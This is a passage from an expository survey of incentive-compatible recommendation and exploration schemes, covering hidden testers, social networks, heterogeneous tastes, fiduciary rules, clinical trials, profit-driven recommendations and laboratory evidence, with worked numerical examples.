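Their proof does not account for what a repeated request reveals about option 1. If option 1 had paid less than 0.4, even an informed person would have tried option 2 the first time. A repeated request therefore means that option 1 paid more than 0.4, and anyone who knew it was a repeat would refuse. The scheme still works in the example because uninformed people can't tell whether a request is a repeat. When the third person hears "take option 2", the cases where somebody has already found option 2 better add 0.16 to her expected gain, and the cases where nobody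 has tried it subtract 0.14.

If more than about 64% of people were informed, the person asked to test would refuse. The designer would then have to wait longer before requesting tests in the cases where option 1 gave a reward above 0.8. If everybody sees the record, the designer can't help by sending messages, and the outcome is the same as under full disclosure.

### Choosing anything that is not clearly worse

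Private news also makes it hard for people to work out what their predecessors did, since those choices depended on news they haven't seen. Chakarov and colleagues therefore assume only that people avoid dominated options. An option is dominated if another is at least as good on average in every case the person considers possible, and better in at least one. A case combines a prior with a way earlier people might reasonably have behaved. The designer can send any message, not just advice.

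This also covers people who are indifferent between options. Suppose option 1 always pays 0.5 and option 2 pays an unknown amount, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The first person may choose either, and nobody can assign a probability to her choice. If she takes option 2, the designer tells the second person what it paid. If she takes option 1, the designer sends a random number between 0.5 and 1 instead. A second person who gets a number above 0.5 doesn't know which option the first person took, but option 2 is better in one case and equally good on average in the other, so she takes it. After two people have chosen, the designer knows both payoffs.

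People may also have several priors in mind. Suppose they know that one option pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, but have no idea which is which. Either choice is reasonable for the first person, and one result is enough for the designer to know what to recommend next.

A third option can prevent this learning. Suppose either option 1 pays 0.5 and option 2 pays nothing, or the reverse. Option 3 is equally likely to pay 0.25 or 0.55. Until someone tries option 1 or 2, option 3 is never dominated, because each of the other two might pay nothing. Everyone may therefore take option 3 forever, even if it pays only 0.25. If people followed any undominated advice, the designer could have the first person try option 3 and the second try option 1, and would then know which option is best.

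Ignoring small differences can have a similar effect. Suppose option 1 is equally likely to pay 0 or 1, option 2 is equally likely to pay 0.46 or 0.52, and people don't bother to switch for a gain of less than 0.08. Option 1 pays 0.5 on average and option 2 pays 0.49, so everyone might take option 2 and never discover whether option 1 pays 1. People who cared about every difference would start with option 1.

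| Situation | Can regret grow more slowly than T if people follow any acceptable advice? | Can it if they may take any undominated option? |
|---|---|---|
| Half the people privately see the record | No | Yes |
| Everybody sees the record | No | No |
| The first person is indifferent | Yes | Yes |
| Two priors, two options | Yes | Yes |
| Two priors, with option 3 as a safe choice | Yes | No |
| People ignore differences below 0.08 | Yes | No |

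### Seeing what friends chose

People who can't see the record may still see what their friends chose. In *Economic Recommendation Systems*, Bahar, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2015) study this case with two options whose payoffs are fixed, where people see their friends' choices but not the resulting payoffs.

The earlier schemes can fail if a person sees even one other person's choice. In the running example, the designer asks the second person to test option 2 if option 1 paid up to 0.8, and the third person if it paid more. If the third person sees that the second took option 1, she knows that option 1 paid more than 0.8 and that nobody has tested option 2, so she refuses to test it.

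Bahar and colleagues use testers who don't rely on each other's results. The running example needs three:

- The designer recommends option 2 to tester A if option 1 paid less than 0.8.
- Tester B gets this recommendation if option 1 paid less than 0.4 or between 0.8 and 0.966.
- Tester C gets it if option 1 paid less than 0.4 or more than 0.966.

In each case, option 1's average payoff is at most 0.4, so the tester is willing to try option 2. At least one of the three people tries option 2, whatever payoff option 1 gave.

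The testers must not see one another, and no other person may see two of them, because that person's choice could reveal what the testers did. If nobody has more than ten friends, each tester rules out at most 110 others: her friends and their friends. The designer can therefore find all three testers among about the first 225 people, and recommends option 1 to everybody else in the meantime. In a crowd of N people with at most N^α friends each, the search takes on the order of N^(2α) people, which is a vanishing share of the crowd if α is below 1/2.

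A few people may have more friends than this. If there are at most N^β of them, the designer can still succeed as long as

2α + β < 1

When a well-connected person takes option 1, all her friends learn that nobody has tested option 2 yet. The next testers would then have less reason to hope that option 1 paid little. The designer therefore divides the payoffs below 0.4 into parts and uses a new part after each such person arrives. This requires more testers, because each part can support fewer tests.

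If everyone sees everyone else's choices, the designer can't always get option 2 tested. The first person to try it would know she was first, so she would try it only if she believed that option 1 pays at most 0.4 on average. Testing option 2 in every case would make that average 0.5. Bahar and colleagues call their condition tight because this case, with α = 0 and β = 1, lies exactly on its boundary. But the second person can still test option 2 whenever option 1 paid up to 0.8, which leaves an expected loss of about 8 in a crowd of 1,000, compared with 72 under full disclosure.

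### Meeting the previous guest

People sometimes also learn how another person's choice turned out. Bahar, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2018), in *Recommendation Systems and Self Motivated Users*, imagine an innkeeper who wants to know whether a new restaurant is better than the old one but can't try it himself. He has a single room, and each arriving guest meets the departing one and hears where she ate and whether she liked it.

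Suppose the old restaurant is known to satisfy 50% of its diners, and the new one is equally likely to satisfy 80% or 30%. The first guest tries the new one because she expects it to satisfy 55%. If she has a bad meal, that estimate falls to 41% and the second guest goes to the old restaurant. The third guest and everyone after him can infer why and do the same. This happens 20% of the time even if the new restaurant is the better one.

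Bahar and colleagues propose that the innkeeper proceed in three phases. Running an earlier scheme on every other guest would not solve the problem, because the guests in between pass on information through their choices. Let n be the number of meals guests must eat at the new restaurant before the innkeeper can judge it.

1. The first n guests choose for themselves.
2. If they all went to the new restaurant and mostly liked it, the innkeeper tosses a biased coin and either recommends it to everyone from then on or announces a switching phase. After any other result, he always announces a switching phase. He chooses the bias so that a guest who knew only about the announcement would be indifferent between the restaurants. In the example, good results must lead to a switching phase about 58% of the time. In this phase, he sends a guest to the new restaurant if the previous one went to the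 old restaurant or had a good meal at the new one. After a bad meal at the new restaurant, he sends the next guest to the old one.
3. After n switches in each direction, the innkeeper knows enough to recommend the better restaurant to everyone.

Guests arrive in random order, and the number of switches is the same whether the new restaurant is good or bad. A guest therefore can't infer from a request to switch which restaurant is better, and she remains indifferent. In a finite crowd, the guests may run out before the innkeeper has made all the switches, so they are no longer exactly indifferent. He restores their indifference with a small payment for each switch. The total can be as small as he likes if the crowd is large enough.

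### People who start from different beliefs

The earlier schemes that need little knowledge of people's beliefs still require everyone to rank the options in the same order at the outset. Ramalingam and colleagues drop this requirement. Their designer needs low swap regret but no knowledge of anyone's prior, and two people's priors may contradict each other.

Swap regret measures how much better the crowd could have done by replacing each recommendation with another option. The replacement may depend on the recommendation but not on the person:

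swap regret = max over φ of Σ_t [payoff of φ(a_t) at t − payoff of a_t at t]

Here a_t is the option recommended to person t, and φ is a rule such as "if option 1 is recommended, take option 3; otherwise, follow the recommendation". Ordinary regret only allows replacing everyone's recommendation with the same option.

Ordinary regret and swap regret can differ when payoffs change over time and there are at least three options. Suppose the designer recommends option 1 to the first 50 people and option 2 to the next 50, and each recommended option pays 0.5. Option 1 would have paid the second group nothing, and option 2 would have paid the first group nothing. Option 3 would have paid 0.6 to the first group and nothing to the second. No single option would have been better for the whole crowd than the recommendations were, so ordinary regret is not positive. But the people told to take option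 1 would each have gained 0.1 by taking option 3 instead, so swap regret is 5.

Suppose someone hears "take option 1" and thinks she is equally likely to be anywhere in the line. She is then equally likely to be any of the people who get this recommendation, so her expected gain from switching to option 3 is the average gain in that group. If swap regret is zero, that average can't be positive, which is what incentive compatibility requires. This holds for every sequence of payoffs, so her beliefs about payoffs don't matter. Kremer and colleagues' blocks of positions rely on a similar uncertainty about position.

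Low average regret over the whole line means little to someone who knows that she is the 113,495th person. Most people will have only a rough idea of their place. The designer therefore needs low regret on every long stretch of the line at once, which existing bandit algorithms can achieve. In a crowd of T people, their total regret on any stretch is at most of order √T, ignoring logarithms. If someone's possible places cover a stretch of length L, her average regret over those places is at most of order √T/L, so the guarantee is useful only when L is well above √T.

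Ramalingam and colleagues illustrate this with uncertainty of about 500 places in either direction. In a crowd of a million, that range covers only about 1,000 places, or √T, which is too short for the guarantee. The next table applies their formula to two options with fixed payoffs between 0 and 1. It assumes that people give each option at least a 20% chance of being better than the other by 0.2 or more, and it sets an unspecified constant in the formula to 1.

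| Number of places a person considers possible, out of 1,000,000 | Most she could expect to gain by ignoring the recommendation |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | No useful guarantee |
| 100,000 | 0.47 |
| 300,000 | 0.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 |

These are upper limits, and the actual gains may be much smaller. But they show that the designer has given up exact incentive compatibility. Following the recommendations is only an approximate Bayes-Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody can expect to gain more than a small amount by deviating if everybody else complies.

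The guarantee also requires people to hold two beliefs, which don't have to be correct. First, they must give every option a reasonable chance of being clearly the best, because a recommendation that almost nobody receives can be bad even when total regret is low. Second, they must believe that payoffs change slowly, by well below 1/√T from one person to the next, where T is the number of people. For a million people, that threshold is 0.001, which still allows payoffs to change completely between the first person and the last.

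### People with different tastes

People who agree about the facts may still want different things. In *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents*, Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2019) give each person a type, such as vegan or meat-lover, that determines what she gets from each option. The designer may know her type before making a recommendation, learn it afterwards from a survey, or never learn it.

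In the example, people are of two types, in equal numbers. Option A suits everyone moderately well, while option B suits only one type, and at first nobody knows which one.

| Option | Payoff to the type that B suits | Payoff to the other type |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 0 |

Everyone starts with A, which pays 2.5 on average, while B pays 2. If the first person is vegan and gets 3 from A, a designer who knows her type can tell that B suits vegans and can send later vegans to B. The average payoff is then 3. If types stay hidden, A pays 2 and 3 equally often whichever type B suits, so the designer learns nothing and everyone stays at A, getting 2.5 on average.

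More variety in tastes can therefore make learning harder when types are hidden. If only vegans came, the first payoff would reveal whether B suited them. When the designer learns people's types, though, adding a new type never reduces what the others can explore, because the designer can send people of the new type to whatever they like best and otherwise ignore them. Their results may also reveal something useful to everyone else.

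If types are known in advance, the designer explores in phases. In each phase, the designer gets every type to try every option that the data so far make acceptable to that type, then pools the results. One type's results may make an option acceptable to another type. Each productive phase adds at least one new combination of type and option, so the number of phases is limited.

Learning people's types only after they choose makes little difference in the long run. The designer then recommends a menu, with one option for each type. Before each test, it guesses the newcomer's type and gives that type the recommendation it would have made had it known the type. For every other type, the menu lists the option that looks best given the prior and that one recommendation, so the rest of the menu reveals nothing more. If the newcomer later reports a different type, the designer ignores the result.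 With four types, one guess in four is right, so exploration takes about four times as long. People have no reason to lie about their type, because they report it after choosing.

Hidden types are harder because people of different types may choose the same option from a menu, so the designer can't tell which type received the payoff it sees. The designer has to try each menu many times and still knows only roughly how the menu performs.

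| When the designer learns a person's type | Total shortfall from the best attainable payoff | Do people follow willingly? |
|---|---|---|
| Before recommending | Stays below a constant | Yes |
| After the choice | Stays below a constant, but exploration takes longer | Yes |
| Never | At most of order log T | Only if they accept a small expected loss |

The best attainable payoff in the last row may itself be lower, as in the example (2.5 instead of 3). In all three cases, the best attainable payoff again covers only options that people can be persuaded to try.

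## What each person is promised, and whether people follow such advice

When a designer recommends an untested option, it often expects the person who follows the advice to lose by it. Whether that is fair depends on what the designer has promised her. It could promise any of the following:

- On average, she will do at least as well as she would without the designer.
- Whatever recommendation she receives, she will do best on average by following it.
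- She will not end up with less than she would have got by refusing.

Incentive-compatible recommendations keep the first two promises but not the last.

With two options, the first two promises are equivalent. A person on her own would take option 1, so the scheme leaves her no worse off on average exactly when "take option 2" is good advice on average. With three options, the promises can differ. Suppose option 1 always pays 5, and options 2 and 3 either pay 6 and 9 or both pay nothing, with equal probability. A designer who knows the payoffs recommends option 2 if it pays 6, and otherwise option 1. A person who follows this advice gets 5.5 on average, more than the 5 she would get on her own. But anyone who hears "take option 2" can work out that option 3 pays 9, and will take that instead.

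In Kremer and colleagues' example with two options, person 3 is probably the first to try option 2 when she is told to take it. On average, following this advice leaves her no worse off than taking option 1. But she has a 40% chance of getting less than option 1 would have given her, and in those cases she gets 3.4 less on average.

### Fairness to those who explore

One objection is that the designer uses person 3 for other people's benefit without telling her. In *Fiduciary Bandits*, Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2019) expect users to see such advice as a "betrayal of trust". Kremer and colleagues themselves write that Waze "sacrifices" some drivers to improve the service for others.

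One reply is that the policy is public, so person 3 knows that her recommendation may be a test and how likely that is. This is a good answer for someone who understands the policy, but few website users will have read the rules, let alone calculated the odds. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* allows for people who trust a third party to check the policy for them, but they would still need to know that the site runs tests.

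The same paper argues that experiments don't lower anyone's expected payoff, because anyone can ignore the recommendation and take the option that looked best at the start. That is true compared with knowing nothing, but person 3 gets 0.25 less on average than with an open record. A site that replaced its public reviews with such recommendations would therefore make some early users worse off on average.

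Another reply is that unpaid trials avoid some selection bias. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* notes that payments for joining a medical trial may appeal mostly to poorer patients, and that money doesn't fully make up for a bad medical outcome. Using recommendations instead of payments may therefore spread the risks of testing more evenly across rich and poor. But better data mainly benefit people who come later, and don't address person 3's complaint.

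### Medical trials

The case for these schemes is strongest in medical trials. The schemes assume commitment and secrecy, which are doubtful assumptions for a website but normal practice in a trial. Li and Slivkins (2022), in *Incentivizing Participation in Clinical Trials*, point out that regulators typically require researchers to fix a trial's design in advance and explain it to patients, who can then give informed consent. Researchers also routinely keep interim results secret, because patients and doctors who knew them might favour the treatment that was ahead. In Li and Slivkins's model, patients don't see which treatment they get and can't switch, so they only have to prefer taking part to staying out.

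Researchers would like to assign treatments evenly at random, but each patient wants the better treatment. Li and Slivkins propose a short warm-up stage, perhaps with paid volunteers. In the main stage, researchers assign some patients a treatment at random and give the rest whichever treatment did better in the warm-up.

Suppose the standard drug cures 50% of patients and anyone can get it outside the trial. A new drug cures either 70% or 20%, with equal probability. If the trial split patients evenly between the drugs, they would expect a 47.5% chance of a cure and would stay away. If the warm-up shows which drug is better, the trial can assign 80% of patients at random and give the other 20% the better drug. Patients then expect a 50% chance of a cure, the same as outside the trial. The worse drug still goes to 40% of them, so the variance of its estimated cure rate is only about 25% higher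 than with an even split.

However, if the warm-up has shown that the new drug is worse, patients who join have only a 38% chance of a cure, and the researchers know that these patients would have a 50% chance elsewhere. The patients consented to the design, but they might not have done so if they had known this result.

### Stricter safeguards

The law has a stricter standard, the fiduciary duty, which requires an adviser to use everything they know in the client's interest. A designer under this duty would always recommend what currently looks best, and would learn no more than a crowd under full disclosure. Bahar and colleagues think there may be no alternative in banking or health care. For other cases they propose two weaker rules, both based on what the designer knows at the time:

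- Under the ex-post rule, the designer never recommends an option that looks worse than option 1.
- Under the ex-ante rule, the designer may draw the recommendation from a lottery, as long as the lottery as a whole looks at least as good as option 1.

In one example, each of three options has a fixed payoff that is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 30 for option 1, 0 to 20 for option 2 and 0 to 10 for option 3. The average payoffs are therefore 15, 10 and 5. Suppose option 1 turns out to pay 8. The ex-post rule then allows a test of option 2 but not of option 3. The ex-ante rule also allows a lottery that picks option 2 with probability 60% and option 3 with probability 40%, because the lottery's average payoff is 8.

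| Rule | Tests if option 1 paid 4 | Tests if option 1 paid 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiduciary duty | Option 2; option 3 only if option 2 pays 5 or less | Option 2 |
| Ex-post rule | Options 2 and 3 | Option 2 |
| Ex-ante rule | Options 2 and 3 | Option 2, and at least 40% of the time also option 3 |

The order of testing matters under the ex-ante rule. If the designer tests option 2 first and it pays 8 or less, nothing is left to balance the risk of option 3.

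With only two options, neither rule allows more testing than full disclosure does, because a lottery between options 1 and 2 looks at least as good as option 1 only if option 2 itself looks at least as good. In the running example, either rule would bring the expected loss for a crowd of 1,000 back to about 72.

With more options, the loss from the ex-ante rule depends on the payoffs. Bahar and colleagues show that with 30 options and payoffs from 0 to 30, a designer without the rule can in some cases achieve about 19 times as much. But if every option's payoff is spread evenly over the same range, and option 1 looks only slightly better at the start, a designer without the rule achieves at most 8/7 as much. They also show that people will follow these recommendations voluntarily if the designer gives them to one randomly chosen person in each block. The total payoff lost by doing so stays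 bounded as the crowd grows.

Some people still get a bad draw under the ex-ante rule. Someone the lottery sends to option 3 can expect 5, and the designer knows that she could have had 8. But given everything the designer knew, the lottery was a fair bet for her. Person 3 has no such guarantee in Kremer and colleagues' scheme.

### Designers who can depart from their policy

People can rely on these promises only if the designer keeps to the announced policy. In Kremer and colleagues' example, a designer with a very large crowd would be tempted to send the second person to option 2 almost regardless of what option 1 paid. If the second person knew this, she would expect to earn 2 less by complying and would refuse.

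Commitment is not always necessary in simpler settings. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), a sender chooses which experiments to run and which results to show. The sender can still do as well as with commitment if the sender can always run at least one experiment and the receiver has a response that the sender never prefers to the ones the sender is aiming for. For a prosecutor who always wants a conviction, acquittal is such a response.

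Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can secretly run more and show only some of the results. This sender can't do as well as with full commitment if the receiver is unsure enough about how many extra experiments are possible and the sender could gain by picking among the results. Suppose the prosecutor in the earlier example secretly repeats the investigation once if it clears the defendant. It would then incriminate 67% of innocent defendants instead of 43%. Only 39% of incriminated defendants would be guilty, so a judge who suspected this would acquit them all.

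The receivers in these two papers see some evidence. Someone who gets only a recommendation sees none, and would find it even harder to notice a broken promise. A sender's good intentions help only if people believe in them. Ballyk models a sender who wants what the receiver wants, but the receiver isn't sure of this. The sender's best option is to give the most useful recommendations that the receiver is still willing to follow.

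### Designers who profit from sales

A company can follow its policy and still give bad advice. Peitz and Sobolev (2025), in *Inflated Recommendations*, study a firm that recommends its own product and earns money from each sale. They cite a 2019 newspaper report that Amazon had changed its search ranking to favour more profitable items.

In an example of their model, some customers are flexible and value the product at 90. The others are picky and value it at 110 if it suits them and 30 if it doesn't. Both cases are equally likely, and only the firm knows which is true. Each unit costs the firm 75, so selling one to a picky customer it doesn't suit wastes 45.

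The firm charges 90, the most that flexible customers will pay. It recommends the product to every picky customer it suits and to a third of those it doesn't. The product then has a 75% chance of suiting a picky customer who gets a recommendation. It is worth 90 to her on average, so she is willing to buy. The firm makes 15 on each extra sale, and a quarter of picky buyers regret their purchase.

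Customers know this policy, and following it is no worse on average than buying nothing, so the recommendations are incentive-compatible. Later people at least learn something about option 2 from person 3's loss, but nobody learns anything from these bad purchases, because the firm already knew whom the product would suit.

A regulator could require honest recommendations, but Peitz and Sobolev show that this can backfire when a platform makes the recommendations and a separate seller sets the prices. The platform may then prefer to serve only picky customers, at a price of 110, and leave flexible ones to the seller's own, less convenient site. Suppose the inconvenience of using that site reduces a customer's benefit by 10. If 20% of customers are picky, the requirement removes a loss of 1.50 per customer. If half are picky, it raises the loss from 3.75 to 5. The firms bear this increase,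 because customers on average gain nothing from buying in either case.

### Do people follow the advice?

Laboratory experiments suggest that people respond sensibly to a better-informed sender whose rule they know. Nguyen (2017), in *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory*, tested Kamenica and Gentzkow's model with virtual cards and envelopes. The sender decided how to put cards of different colours into coloured envelopes, and the computer drew one envelope at random. The receiver saw the envelope's colour and guessed the card's colour. According to Lu (2017), in *Discussion of "Bayesian Persuasion"*, receivers made the best possible guess more than 90% of the time. Senders did less well. In pilot sessions, their choices among six strategies looked random.

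Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego also found general support for the theory's account of commitment, though behaviour differed significantly from its quantitative predictions. The rules on verifiability mattered in ways the theory does not predict. This is a warning for designers who give people only a recommendation, which they cannot verify.

None of these experiments tested sequential exploration, in which each person's result shapes the advice to those who come later. A receiver who guesses the colour of a card has no reason to suspect that the sender is using her to gather information. An average over easy and hard guesses is also weak evidence of how someone who is exactly indifferent, as person 3 is, would respond to advice.

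Slivkins lists several reasons why people might refuse to follow the advice, including dislike of risk and of being singled out to explore. Person 3, for example, will take option 1 if she dislikes risk at all. Once she hears "take option 2", both options are worth 1.0 to her on average, but option 2 could be worth anything from −5 to 5, while option 1 must be worth between −1 and 2.46.

The designer can allow for reluctance by testing less at first. In the herding experiments, half the participants gave up their own signal only when the odds against it reached about 1.6:1. Suppose people in Kremer and colleagues' example comply only if their expected gain is at least 1.6 times their expected loss. The second person's threshold then falls from 1 to 0.79 and the third person's from 2.46 to 1.89. In a very large crowd, the designer can still get option 2 tested whatever reward option 1 gave,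 but the last tester is person 8 instead of person 6.
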